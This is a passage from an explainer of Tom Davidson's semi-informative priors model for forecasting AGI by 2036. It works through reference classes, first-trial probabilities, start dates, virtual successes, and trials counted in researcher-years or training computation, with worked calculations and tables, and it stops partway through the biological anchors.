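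The count of two is also open to dispute. Davidson allows that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's, which would make the count zero. If AGI would be more transformative than farming or industry, developments of its kind must be rarer than the calculation assumes. He rates the reference class as somewhat informative because it addresses a common objection but contains few cases.

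### Notable mathematical conjectures

AGI might depend on a single deep insight, such as a new algorithm. If so, developing it could resemble proving a famous conjecture, where mathematicians try for years until someone finds the right idea. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) provides data on how long this takes. In 2014 AI Impacts, a project that studies questions about the future of AI, collected the conjectures it found on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians had proposed and resolved each one. It updated the list in 2020.

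Many of the conjectures were still open. Leaving them out would make mathematics look easier than it is, the same bias that affects Davidson's list of successful technologies. The researchers therefore used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. For each age, it estimates the share of conjectures still open at that age that were solved soon afterwards. An unsolved conjecture counts as a failure for as long as people have been able to work on it, and drops out of the calculation after that.

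AI Impacts found that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely: half the conjectures are still open after 117 years, a quarter after 234, and so on. The chance of a solution in any one year is then:

1 − (1/2)^(1/117) ≈ 0.0059, or about 1/170

Davidson uses this yearly chance of 1/170 as the first-trial probability, which gives a 6.4% chance of AGI by 2036. But his model does not fit the data exactly. On an exponential curve, a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one, so past failure is no reason for pessimism. In his model, each failure lowers the estimate, and a first-trial probability of 1/170 implies a median wait of 169 years, compared with 117 in the data. Keeping the yearly chance fixed at 1/170 would raise the probability of AGI by 2036 from 6.4% to 9.0%. The 6.4% figure is still reasonable for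 someone who doubts that AGI is much like a conjecture, because each year without AGI is then a reason to suspect that it is harder to develop.

The researchers warn that biases have probably distorted their data. They could only include conjectures that people remember as notable, and a problem may become notable partly because it stays unsolved for a long time. Problems solved within a few months may never have got a Wikipedia page.

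The pace of mathematics may also have changed since the last update. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that many mathematicians see a phase transition in the mathematical capability of AI models, which the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon described as "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". If conjectures are now being resolved faster, a half-life of 117 years will be too long for future conjectures. But this shouldn't affect Davidson's prior, which deliberately excludes evidence about how capable AI has become, including any speed-up it causes in mathematics.

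Davidson rates mathematical conjectures the least informative of the four reference classes, although he says they have the best data. He doubts that solving a conjecture resembles building AGI. A conjecture is a precise statement, and mathematicians can agree when someone has settled it, whereas AGI is a much broader goal.

### Choosing the range

The table lists the values from all four classes and the forecasts they imply, with a few intermediate values for comparison. The forecasts use one virtual success and a start date of 1956.

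| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research | Chance of AGI by 2036, after failure to 2020 | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | Optimistic estimate from ambitious technologies |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | Looser cap from technologies under development |
| 1/130 | 44% | 7.7% | Cap from transformative developments |
| 1/170 | 37% | 6.4% | Estimate from mathematical conjectures |
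| 1/200 | 33% | 5.7% | |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | Conservative estimate from ambitious technologies; stricter cap from technologies under development |
| 1/500 | 17% | 2.8% | |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | |
| 1/2000 | 4.8% | 0.77% | |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.52% | Lower bound from ambitious technologies |

Davidson concludes that the first-trial probability should lie between 1/1000 and 1/100. He prefers the higher end and, if he has to pick one number, chooses about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks values below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to justify. His range gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036, with a best guess of around 4%. He reports two significant figures so that readers can compare the rows of his tables, but he doesn't think the second is meaningful.

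Davidson says he didn't find a precise formula useful for combining the four classes, and it is hard to see what formula would work. Some of the values are estimates and others are only upper or lower limits, and averaging an estimate with a limit makes no sense. The values also conflict, since the optimistic estimate of 1/50 is above every upper limit, and the estimate of 1/170 from conjectures is above the stricter upper limit from technologies under development. A formula would need a weight for each class, and those weights would be as subjective as the final answer.

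The range roughly fits the evidence. The top, 1/100, is the looser cap from technologies under development, and slightly exceeds the cap from transformative developments. Davidson also avoids going much higher because 64 years of failure would then push a forecaster strongly towards thinking that AGI is impossible. The bottom, 1/1000, is his stricter view of what the record of ambitious technologies allows. The central value is about three times the bottom and a third of the top.

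That spacing matters because Davidson considers disagreements of a factor of three reasonable. Moving from 1/300 to 1/100 roughly doubles the forecast for 2036, and moving from 1/300 to 1/1000 cuts it by almost two-thirds. Two people who disagreed by that much couldn't settle the matter using the four classes. They would have to argue about whether AGI is more like the atom bomb or the steam engine, or about how many failed projects the list omits, and the historical record doesn't answer either question. Other reference classes, several of which reviewers proposed, might also have led to a different range.

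The evidence is also too coarse to distinguish between similar definitions of AGI. Davidson admits that his judgements would probably stay the same if he made the goal slightly easier or harder. But dropping the requirement that the programs cost no more than a human, for example, could bring the date of AGI forward by years. Estimating the difficulty of AGI by comparing it with the periodic table and the Industrial Revolution gives no way to tell how much that change should raise the first-trial probability.

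## Sensitivity to the start date and to virtual successes

The forecast of a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 counts failures from 1956 and uses one virtual success. Both choices affect the forecast only through past failures. The next trial's chance of success is 1/(N + n/v), where n is the number of failures since the start date and v is the number of virtual successes. A smaller v makes each failure count more. Moving the start date to 2000 cuts n/v from 64 to 20, while halving v instead raises it to 128. Either change matters if N is 100, but hardly at all if N is 1000.

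### Candidate start dates

Davidson defines the start date as a time such that the failure to develop AGI before it tells us very little about the chance of success afterwards. Nobody built AGI in the fourteenth century, for example, but nobody was in a position to try, so those hundred years are hardly evidence that AGI is difficult. He considers five dates from which failures might begin to count:

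- 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. His colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second, and a billion dollars first bought that much around 2000. If AGI needs this much computing power, earlier researchers would have failed however easy the rest of the problem was.
- 1956, when the field of AI began.
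- 1945, the date of the first digital computer.
- 1650, roughly when philosophers started trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols.
- 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate parts of their work since society began, and AGI would automate all of it.

Davidson mostly uses a start date of 1956, which fits his choice of first-trial probability because he based it mainly on the record of organised research fields. A forecaster who starts counting in antiquity for AGI should arguably do the same for other technologies. Reviewers suggested timing flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, which would make it a project of more than two thousand years. Davidson does not adjust for this in his tables, where he varies the start date but keeps the first-trial probability fixed.

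A start date of 2000 is less consistent with the thought experiment of the forecaster in isolation. This forecaster is supposed to ignore evidence such as estimates of how much computation AGI requires, and the case for 2000 depends on something very close to such an estimate.

Someone might also choose a later start date because AGI couldn't have arrived in the field's first few years. If it had no chance of arriving in the first ten years, counting could begin in 1966. Davidson admits that the chance would really rise gradually, not jump from zero in 1966. Starting in 1966 raises the forecast only slightly, from 4.2% to 4.3% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 8.9% to 9.5% with 1/100.

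His five dates give these chances of AGI by 2036, with one virtual success:

| Start date | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

For example, there were 370 failed years from 1650 to the end of 2020, so a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 16/(100 + 370 + 15), or 3.3%.

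Leaving aside 5000 BC, the start date hardly matters when the first-trial probability is 1/1000, but it matters a good deal at 1/100. It matters far more under Laplace's rule, mostly because that rule sets the first-trial probability at 50%. A late start can raise the forecast only to what it would be with no failures, which is 14% for a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 5.1% for 1/300.

### Correcting for slow progress in the past

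Davidson considers the row for 5000 BC misleading. It seems to show that AGI is extremely unlikely whatever the first-trial probability, but the calculation gives a year in the Bronze Age the same chance of producing AGI as a year in the twenty-first century. Technology advances much faster now by every measure he knows of, including output per person and the productivity of land, even though earlier generations may have made most of the easy discoveries. An ancient year should therefore count as only a small fraction of a trial.

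He calculates the fractions in three ways, each time setting the average year from 1956 to 2020 equal to one trial. Weighting years by world population assumes that twice as many people make twice as much progress. Weighting them by the percentage growth of the world economy comes closer to measuring technology, but the ancient figures are less certain. The third measure, technological progress in the leading countries, is the most relevant and the hardest to estimate. He approximates it with growth in French output per person, because data were available for France and it was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. This probably undercounts ancient progress, which often led to a larger population rather than a better standard of living.

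The last four columns give the chance of AGI by 2036 for different first-trial probabilities, counting from 5000 BC:

| How years are weighted | Trials before 1956 | 1/2 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 168 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Economic growth | 220 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Technological progress | 139 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| No weight before 1956 | 0 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

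With population weights and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the calculation is:

16 / (300 + 168 + 64 + 15) = 16/547 ≈ 2.9%

Nearly seven thousand years count as only 139 to 220 trials, so the forecast falls from 4.2% to about 3% rather than to 0.22%. It stays between about 1% and 7% whatever the first-trial probability, or between 1% and 5% with half a virtual success. Davidson concludes that taking very early start dates seriously is a reason to avoid the top of his range, but not to go below the bottom.

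The same correction should apply to a 1650 start date. If all the years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as at most 220 trials, the years from 1650 to 1956 can't count as 306. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, a 1650 start should therefore give more than 4.0%, rather than the 3.3% in the uncorrected table.

Since past failures act like a lower starting estimate, an early start can be converted into a 1956 one. In Davidson's example, someone who starts from 1/100 in 5000 BC and counts 139 failures by 1956 ends up with the same beliefs as someone who starts from 1/239 in 1956. With half a virtual success, the 139 trials would add 278 to N and give 1/378. (The general formula in his footnote multiplies the failures by the number of virtual successes, but his own update rule requires dividing by it.)

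This equivalence partly answers an objection from a reader commenting on Epoch AI's explainer on the forum LessWrong, who argued that a "first trial" is not clear-cut. Forecasters don't have to agree on which trial came first, since they can account for any earlier efforts in their probability for 1956. But the equivalence doesn't help them choose that probability.

### Choosing the number of virtual successes

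Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes mainly by asking how far decades of failure should change a forecaster's mind. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 1/100 chance of AGI in the first year. The chance for the next year then becomes:

| Virtual successes | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
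| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

If the yearly chance were 1/100, 50 failures in a row would happen about 61% of the time. That result is too ordinary to justify cutting the estimate to 1/600, so 0.1 virtual successes seems too low. 100 failures in a row would happen about 37% of the time, which is mildly surprising, so moving the estimate only to 1/110 seems too small an update. Each of these updates would suit someone with particular knowledge of how hard AGI is, but the forecaster in isolation has none.

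Davidson finds the updates most reasonable with 1 virtual success and next most reasonable with 0.5. These are intuitions, and he expects readers to differ somewhat, but he would be surprised if they preferred values far outside the range from 0.5 to 2. He also has a weaker argument for using no more than 1. He thinks that p, the fixed chance of success per trial, is more likely to be below 1/10,000 than to fall in the next interval of the same width, which ends at 1/5,000. That belief conflicts with using more than 1 virtual success, which makes the probability density for p fall to zero as p approaches zero.

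With a 1956 start, the choice has the following effect on the chance of AGI by 2036:

| First-trial probability | 0.1 virtual successes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.93% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Within Davidson's preferred range of 0.5 to 1, the number of virtual successes changes the forecast by 2.5 percentage points if the first-trial probability is 1/100, and by 0.6 if it is 1/300. Very high values make little further difference because the forecaster has already almost stopped learning from failure. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the forecast levels off at 15%. As the number of virtual successes falls towards zero, the forecast does too.

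The table may exaggerate the effect, because a forecaster who changes the number of virtual successes might also change the first-trial probability. Suppose the forecaster initially believes AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within the first 100 years of research. With one virtual success, that requires a first-trial probability of about 1/100. With half a virtual success, 1/100 gives only a 43% chance, so the forecaster needs a higher first-trial probability. Davidson uses 1/50, which gives an 8.0% chance of AGI by 2036, and concludes that halving the virtual successes lowers the estimate by 0.9 percentage points instead of 2.5.

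That overstates the offset, since 1/50 gives a 56% chance over the century. A 50% chance requires about 1/68, which gives a 2036 forecast of 7.3%. Recalibrating this way recovers a little over a third of the loss.

The number of virtual successes has a larger effect on forecasts for later dates, because the forecaster keeps learning from failures after 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, reducing the number of virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

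### How much past failure can show

After varying the start date and the number of virtual successes, Davidson widens his range for calendar-year trials from 1.5–9% to 1–10% and keeps his central estimate at about 4%. The upper end rises because he gives some weight to a first-trial probability of 1/100 combined with a late start date.

Past failure to develop AGI limits confidence that it will come soon. The 20% ceiling on the forecast for 2036 assumes a 1956 start and one virtual success. It drops to about 11% with half a virtual success, and rises to 44% with one virtual success and a 2000 start. All three ceilings are below 50%, so someone who thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2036 needs evidence beyond calendar-year trials with these inputs.

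The failure to develop AGI so far gives much less support to the view that the chance is tiny. Under Laplace's rule, researchers would have had to fail for almost 1,600 years, rather than 64, before the chance of success in the next 16 years fell to 1%. After 64 failures, a 1% forecast for that period requires a first-trial probability of about 1/1500, so anyone who makes it should already have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take about 1,500 years. Adding 220 trials for the years since 5000 BC only changes the required first-trial probability to about 1/1300.

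A forecaster can get a low figure from a higher first-trial probability by using very few virtual successes, as the 2.0% in the table shows. But this means assuming from the outset that AGI was either fairly easy or extremely hard to develop, and only because of that assumption do the failures lower the forecast so much.

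## Counting research effort instead of years

If each calendar year is a trial, 1957 and 2019 each count as one failed attempt to build AGI, even though only a few people worked on AI in 1957 and more than 20,000 published research on it in 2019. The forecaster in isolation gets a yearly update on how much research people are doing, and ignoring that information seems wasteful. Davidson therefore tries a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years of work on AI so far.

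When the field has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years, the next ten make up one trial. When it has accumulated 100,000, a trial takes a thousand. The definition gives the step from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years the same underlying chance of producing AGI as the step from 100,000 to 200,000. (A total that started from zero would pass through infinitely many 1% increases in its first researcher-year, so the definition only works if people had already done some relevant research before 1956.)

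### Why a trial is a percentage

Davidson justifies the percentage with a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

Ȧ = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, Ȧ is the rate at which it rises, L is the number of AI researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects current research. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, for example by giving them better tools. If φ is below zero, earlier discoveries make them less productive, perhaps because the easy ideas have already been found.

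He needs two assumptions to get from this equation to his definition. The first is that φ is less than 1. If φ were 1, the growth rate of technology would be proportional to the number of researchers. But during the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate, so Jones ruled out a φ of 1 or more. The second assumption is that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

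The derivation then takes three steps:

1. Divide both sides by A^φ, which leaves δ × L on the right.
2. Add up both sides over time. The researchers at work in each year add up to R, the total researcher-years so far, so the right side becomes δ × R. The left side becomes A^(1 − φ)/(1 − φ).
3. Solve for A. The result is A = k × R^m, where k is a constant and m is 1/(1 − φ).

A 1% increase in R raises A by 2.01% if φ is 0.5 (so m is 2), but by only about 0.5% if φ is −1 (so m is 1/2). For any given φ, every 1% increase in R raises A by the same percentage, so by the second assumption each such increase has the same chance of producing AGI. Returns diminish in the sense that each extra researcher-year adds a smaller percentage to R, and therefore to A. Davidson adds that his results would stay the same if researchers working at the same time partly duplicated each other's work.

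The second assumption is harder to defend than the first. There is no scale for the level of AI technology, A, so nobody can check whether each 1% increase has the same chance of producing AGI. One could equally assume that each equal absolute increase in A has the same chance, which would make later 1% increases more and more likely to produce AGI. Davidson rejects this because he doesn't see impressive breakthroughs becoming more frequent with each 1% of progress. He also thinks it would make the forecast too narrow, since the effort AGI requires is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The Jones model describes how research turns into progress, but the step from progress to AGI rests on Davidson's judgement.

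### The trouble with single researcher-years

Counting each researcher-year as one trial would be simpler. In the early test with Laplace's rule, this definition produced the highest forecast for 2036, at 71%. A lower first-trial probability would reduce that figure, but Davidson has two other objections to this definition.

If the number of researchers grows exponentially, so does the number of trials per year, and most of the probability falls around a single date. With one virtual success and 11% annual growth, the chance that AGI has arrived rises from 25% to 75% while total research grows ninefold, which takes about 21 years. Changing the first-trial probability shifts that date but doesn't spread the probability much more widely. Davidson thinks that someone deeply uncertain about the difficulty of AGI has no reason to think AGI much more likely to arrive after 50 years of research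 than after 30 or 70.

The other problem with this definition is that the forecaster never loses confidence, however long the research keeps failing, because each year brings enough new trials to outweigh the accumulated failures. If research effort grows 11% a year, the chance of success in the next year levels off at about 10%, even after a thousand or a million years of failure. If a trial is instead defined as a percentage increase in research effort, the number of trials per year stays constant and the chance slowly falls.

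In the Jones model, it would be right to treat each researcher-year as one trial if φ were exactly 1 and each 1% of progress had the same chance of producing AGI. Davidson knows of no evidence that φ is exactly 1, and the result would not hold if φ were even slightly lower.

Davidson also tried making the number of trials in a year proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers at work. This definition allows for diminishing returns when many people work at once, but not for those that build up from one year to the next. The forecasts looked plausible, but he found no simple way to derive the definition from the Jones model. His preferred definition doesn't account for the benefit of spreading research over time, so it counts a thousand people working for one year the same as one person working for a thousand years.

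### Calibrating against typical growth

The new trials need a new first-trial probability. Davidson gets it by converting his calendar-year estimate of 1/300, rather than by looking up how many researcher-years other ambitious projects took. He based that estimate on research fields in general, without considering how fast AI research was growing, so he treats it as correct for a field that grows at a typical rate. If AI research grows at that rate, the new definition should give the same forecasts as before, but if it grows faster, more trials happen each year and AGI becomes more likely.

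He mainly uses 4.3% a year for typical growth. This was the average growth in the effective number of US researchers between 1930 and 2014, according to work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. AI research would have grown at this rate if it had remained a fixed share of all US research. Growth of 4.3% produces about 4.2 trials a year, so matching the calendar-year forecasts requires a first-trial probability of roughly 1/1270.

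For actual growth, he uses about 11%. The easiest way to see the effect is to convert AI's history into years of typical growth by multiplying by 11/4.3:

Past failures: 64 × 11/4.3 ≈ 164

Trials still to come by 2036: 16 × 11/4.3 ≈ 41

Chance of AGI by 2036: 41 / (299 + 164 + 41) = 41/504 ≈ 8%

The 299 virtual failures are the same as in the calendar-year calculation, which gave 4.2%, because the forecaster's initial belief about a typical field hasn't changed. (Because growth compounds, the exact multiplier is 2.48 instead of 2.56. This lowers the result only slightly, and Davidson reports 7.9%.)

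The table below shows his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 for other inputs, with typical growth at 4.3%. Each column uses a different calendar-year first-trial probability.

| How trials are counted | 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Researcher-years, AI research growing at 3% | 11% | 7.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Researcher-years, growing at 7% | 14% | 11% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
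| Researcher-years, growing at 11% | 16% | 13% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| Researcher-years, growing at 16% | 17% | 15% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| Researcher-years, growing at 21% | 17% | 16% | 11% | 5.3% |

Faster growth in research effort raises the forecast most when the first-trial probability is low. Switching from calendar years to research effort growing at 11% a year more than doubles the forecast for a first-trial probability of 1/1000, but raises it by only about a third for 1/50. Growth increases the number of past failures as well as future trials, and when the first-trial probability is high, those failures already dominate the calculation. For the same reason, no constant growth rate can raise the forecast above the 20% ceiling that applied to calendar years with a 1956 start and one virtual success.

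Davidson takes his range of 2% to 15% from this table. The low end combines a first-trial probability of 1/1000 with 7% growth, and the high end combines 1/100 with 16%. With half a virtual success, the high end falls to 9%. With one virtual success and a count that starts in 2000 instead of 1956, the high end rises to 25%, because the forecaster then ignores most of the failures but still expects rapid growth until 2036.

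### How fast a typical field grows

The doubling from 4% to 8% depends on the typical growth rate used for comparison, and 4.3% may be too low. Growth rates differ widely between fields, and a national total mostly reflects the big ones. In Davidson's example, a few large fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8% could produce an average of 4.3%. AI was a new and tiny field in 1956, so small fields seem the better comparison. Ideally, Davidson would have used the average growth rate of the fields behind his estimate of 1/300, but several of those projects, such as the periodic table and the steam engine, ended before the US figures begin.

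He therefore repeats the calculation with typical growth of 8.6%, near the top of the range Bloom and his co-authors found for individual fields. The central forecast drops to 5.1%, less than a percentage point above the calendar-year result. (The appendix table with these results is labeled 4.3%, but its figures match 8.6%.) Someone who thinks young, ambitious fields usually grow this fast has little reason to prefer researcher-years to calendar years.

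Rapid growth in a field is also partly evidence that earlier research made progress, because people join a field when it is going well. Treating growth purely as an input ignores this, and Davidson acknowledges that none of his definitions models it.

### If growth changes

The calculation assumes a single growth rate from 1956 to 2036, and Joe Halpern, an academic who reviewed the report, doubted that growth would stay exponential. Davidson expects that slower growth in the past would make little difference to the forecast, though it would make some if the change came late. If AI research grew at 4.3% a year until 2020 and at 11% afterwards, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 6.2% instead of 8%, because a faster-growing workforce takes years to have its full effect on the accumulated total.

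Growth in AI research has to slow eventually, or most of humanity would end up working on AI, so Davidson lowers the growth rate to about 4% a year for forecasts beyond 2036. If the number of researchers eventually stops growing, each new trial takes longer than the last, which gives the forecast a very long tail. In one calculation, he lets research grow at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then holds the number of researchers constant. The chance, as judged from 1956, that AGI still hasn't arrived after 10,000 years is then 51%, compared with 3% if each trial is a calendar year.

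### Measuring the growth of AI research

None of the sources that Davidson reviewed directly reported the average growth in the number of AI researchers. He pieced together estimates from the AI Index 2019 (an edition of Stanford's annual survey of the field), the OECD, the technology company Tencent and other sources:

| Evidence | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| OECD count of AI publications, last ten years to 2019 | 3% |
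| OECD count of AI publications, 1980–2019 | 9% |
| AI Index 2019 count of peer-reviewed AI papers, over 20 years | 11.4% |
| 22,400 published researchers in 2019, assuming 10 in 1956 | 13% |
| Tencent estimate of 200,000 researchers in 2017, assuming 10 in 1956 | 17% |
| Attendance at the largest AI conferences, 2011–2018 | 21% |

The philosopher Toby Ord, in an unpublished article, put the growth in researchers between 3% and 12%.

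These are loose proxies. The number of papers can rise because each researcher publishes more, and conferences attract recruiters and curious engineers as well as researchers. The two estimates based on headcounts rely on a guess that there were 10 researchers in 1956. If there were 100, the 13% would fall to about 9%. The headcounts differ almost tenfold, mainly because people disagree about who counts as an AI researcher. The forecast changes proportionally less than the growth rate. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, going from 3% growth to 21% raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 3.2% to 11%.

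More recent figures suggest that growth has been below 11%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average increase of 8.8% a year. The increase in 2024 was 6.3%. This count covers English-language computer science publications, including papers that haven't been peer-reviewed, so some of the difference from the earlier 11.4% may reflect a difference in what was measured. Conference papers alone grew by just under 5% a year over the same period, although some recent papers may not yet be listed under the conference that accepted them.

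The publication counts stop at 2024, and the figures for 2025 are weaker evidence. Attendance at the major conferences that Stanford HAI tracks reached about 101,000 in 2025, but many of these conferences have moved to virtual or hybrid formats, which makes attendance hard to measure or compare over time. Stanford HAI also reports about 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, from a dataset that excludes China and includes people who release models or data. That is ten times Davidson's 2019 figure for published researchers worldwide, so the two counts can't cover the same group. United Nations University notes that AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew by 26% in 2025, but that mostly shows how quickly scientists are adopting AI, not how many people are trying to improve it.

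If AI research grew at 8.8% throughout, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 7.0%. If it grew at 11% until 2020 and 6.3% after that, the chance would be about 6.5%. The slowdown in publications therefore lowers the central forecast by one or two percentage points. Raising typical growth from 4.3% to 8.6%, as Davidson does, lowers it by more.

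## Counting computation instead of years

The forecaster in isolation also hears each year how much computation AI research is using, which has grown much faster than the number of researchers. At 11% growth a year, the number of researchers takes 22 years to increase tenfold. By Davidson's figures, the computation used for the largest AI system grew tenfold about every three and a half years between 1956 and 2020. Some researchers believe this growth is a key driver of AI progress. For this view, Davidson cites Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* and OpenAI's work on "scaling laws".

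His third definition of a trial follows from that belief. A trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop a single AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In 2020 he assumed that GPT-3 had used the most, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a system that used 3.03 × 10²³ would have completed the next trial. A system that uses no more computation than the previous largest does not count as a trial, however good it is.

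The reason for using a percentage is the same as for researcher-years. Davidson takes the Jones model of research and replaces the total researcher-years so far with C, the largest computation so far:

Ȧ = δ × Ċ × A^φ

Here Ċ is the rate at which C is rising. Under the same two assumptions, every 1% rise in C has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. A tenfold increase contains about 231 such rises, so going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP has the same underlying chance as going from 10³⁰ to 10³¹.

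Davidson would have preferred to count all the computation that AI research uses, including experiments and smaller systems, but that is harder to measure and forecast. In an earlier draft he counted each 1% fall in the price of computation as a trial, but he dropped the idea because it left out the growth in spending.

### From one dollar in 1956 to 2036

As with researcher-years, the count can't begin at zero, so Davidson begins with the computation that $1 would buy in 1956. He estimates that the price of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude from then until 2020. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, which adds 6.7 orders of magnitude, for a total of 17.7. (A note in Open Philanthropy's 2021 edition puts the fall in price at 13.5, but his results match 11.) The starting sum is arbitrary, but raising it to $10 or $100 adds only about one or two percentage points to the forecast.

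For the years up to 2036 he assumes that the price falls another hundredfold, and he considers two levels of spending on the largest system:

- The conservative case is $100 million. Spending on the largest systems had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, and GPT-3 was already within about one and a half orders of magnitude of this level.
- The aggressive case is $100 billion, from the high end of a tentative forecast by Ajeya Cotra. He thinks that anyone would spend this much only if earlier systems had already proved profitable.

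At GPT-3's cost, a dollar buys 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the price falls a hundredfold by 2036, a dollar will buy 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The conservative case is then 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 3.3 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. The aggressive case is 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 6.3 orders of magnitude more.

### Calibrating against research effort

The new trials need their own first-trial probability, which Davidson estimates in two ways. One is to convert his existing estimate for research effort. This requires a number he calls X, which is how many doublings of the largest computation give the same chance of AGI as one doubling of total researcher-years.

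He takes X from a finding by OpenAI about ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance 44-fold, which is about 5.5 halvings. If research effort was growing at 11% a year, total researcher-years doubled about once in that time. One doubling of research therefore saved as much as 5.5 doublings of computation would have added, and he uses 5 as his central value. (A note defines X as the effect of computation on progress divided by the effect of research, which is upside down.)

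The calculation is easiest in orders of magnitude, since each contains the same number of trials. The calendar-year estimate of 1/300 has 299 virtual failures, each of them a year in a field growing at the typical 4.3%. Total research grows by about 5.5 orders of magnitude over 299 such years. With X at 5, that is equivalent to 27.3 orders of magnitude of computation, and the forecasts for 2036 are:

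$100 million: 3.3 / (27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3) ≈ 7%

$100 billion: 6.3 / (27.3 + 17.7 + 6.3) ≈ 12%

The table shows Davidson's results for other inputs, which sometimes differ slightly from this rounded arithmetic. Each cell gives the chance of AGI by 2036 with $100 million of spending and then with $100 billion. (The heading of his aggressive table says $100 million, but the figures are for $100 billion.)

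| Calendar-year first-trial probability | Calendar-year trials | X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 16%, 26% | 14%, 23% | 11%, 20% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15%, 25% | 11%, 20% | 8.7%, 15% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 13%, 22% | 7.0%, 13% | 4.4%, 8.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 8.6%, 15% | 3.0%, 5.5% | 1.6%, 3.1% |
| 1/3000 | 0.52% | 4.4%, 8.1% | 1.1%, 2.1% | 0.58%, 1.1% |

Counting computation, which is growing rapidly, can greatly raise the probability of AGI even for a forecaster who starts out extremely sceptical. A forecaster who starts from 1/3000 gives AGI a 0.5% chance by 2036 when counting years, but 8% when counting computation with X at 1 and spending at $100 billion. With X at 10 and spending at $100 million, forecasts are almost the same as when counting years.

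Davidson argues that setting X to 5 is consistent with the idea that computation drives progress. Each doubling of computation then achieves only a fifth as much as a doubling of research, but computation has doubled far more often. It grew by 17.7 orders of magnitude from 1956 to 2020, which is 59 doublings, equivalent to about 12 doublings of research. Actual research, growing at 11% a year, doubled fewer than 10 times.

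One image-recognition test is weak evidence for the value of X. Davidson thinks X may be higher, because researchers also contribute in ways the test doesn't measure, such as inventing new architectures. X could also be lower. If research effort grew 21% a year, as conference attendance did for much of that period, it nearly quadrupled in seven years and X is only about 3, which raises the $100 million forecast from 7% to 9%. Davidson also admits that the forecaster in isolation shouldn't know about the ImageNet result, and says he uses it only as a light anchor.

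He gives the two spending levels equal weight and gets a central estimate of about 10% from this method, with a range of 2% to 25%.

### Calibrating against biology

Davidson's other way of setting the first-trial probability compares AI systems with the processes that produced human intelligence. It uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, and consists of three hypotheses:

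- **Lifetime learning.** A child becomes generally intelligent by learning, and the brain does the necessary computation. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. The hypothesis is that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time someone develops a system with that much computation.
- **Evolution.** Natural selection produced general intelligence by trying out nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra estimated the computation inside all those nervous systems at 10⁴¹ FLOP. The hypothesis gives AGI a 50% chance by that level.
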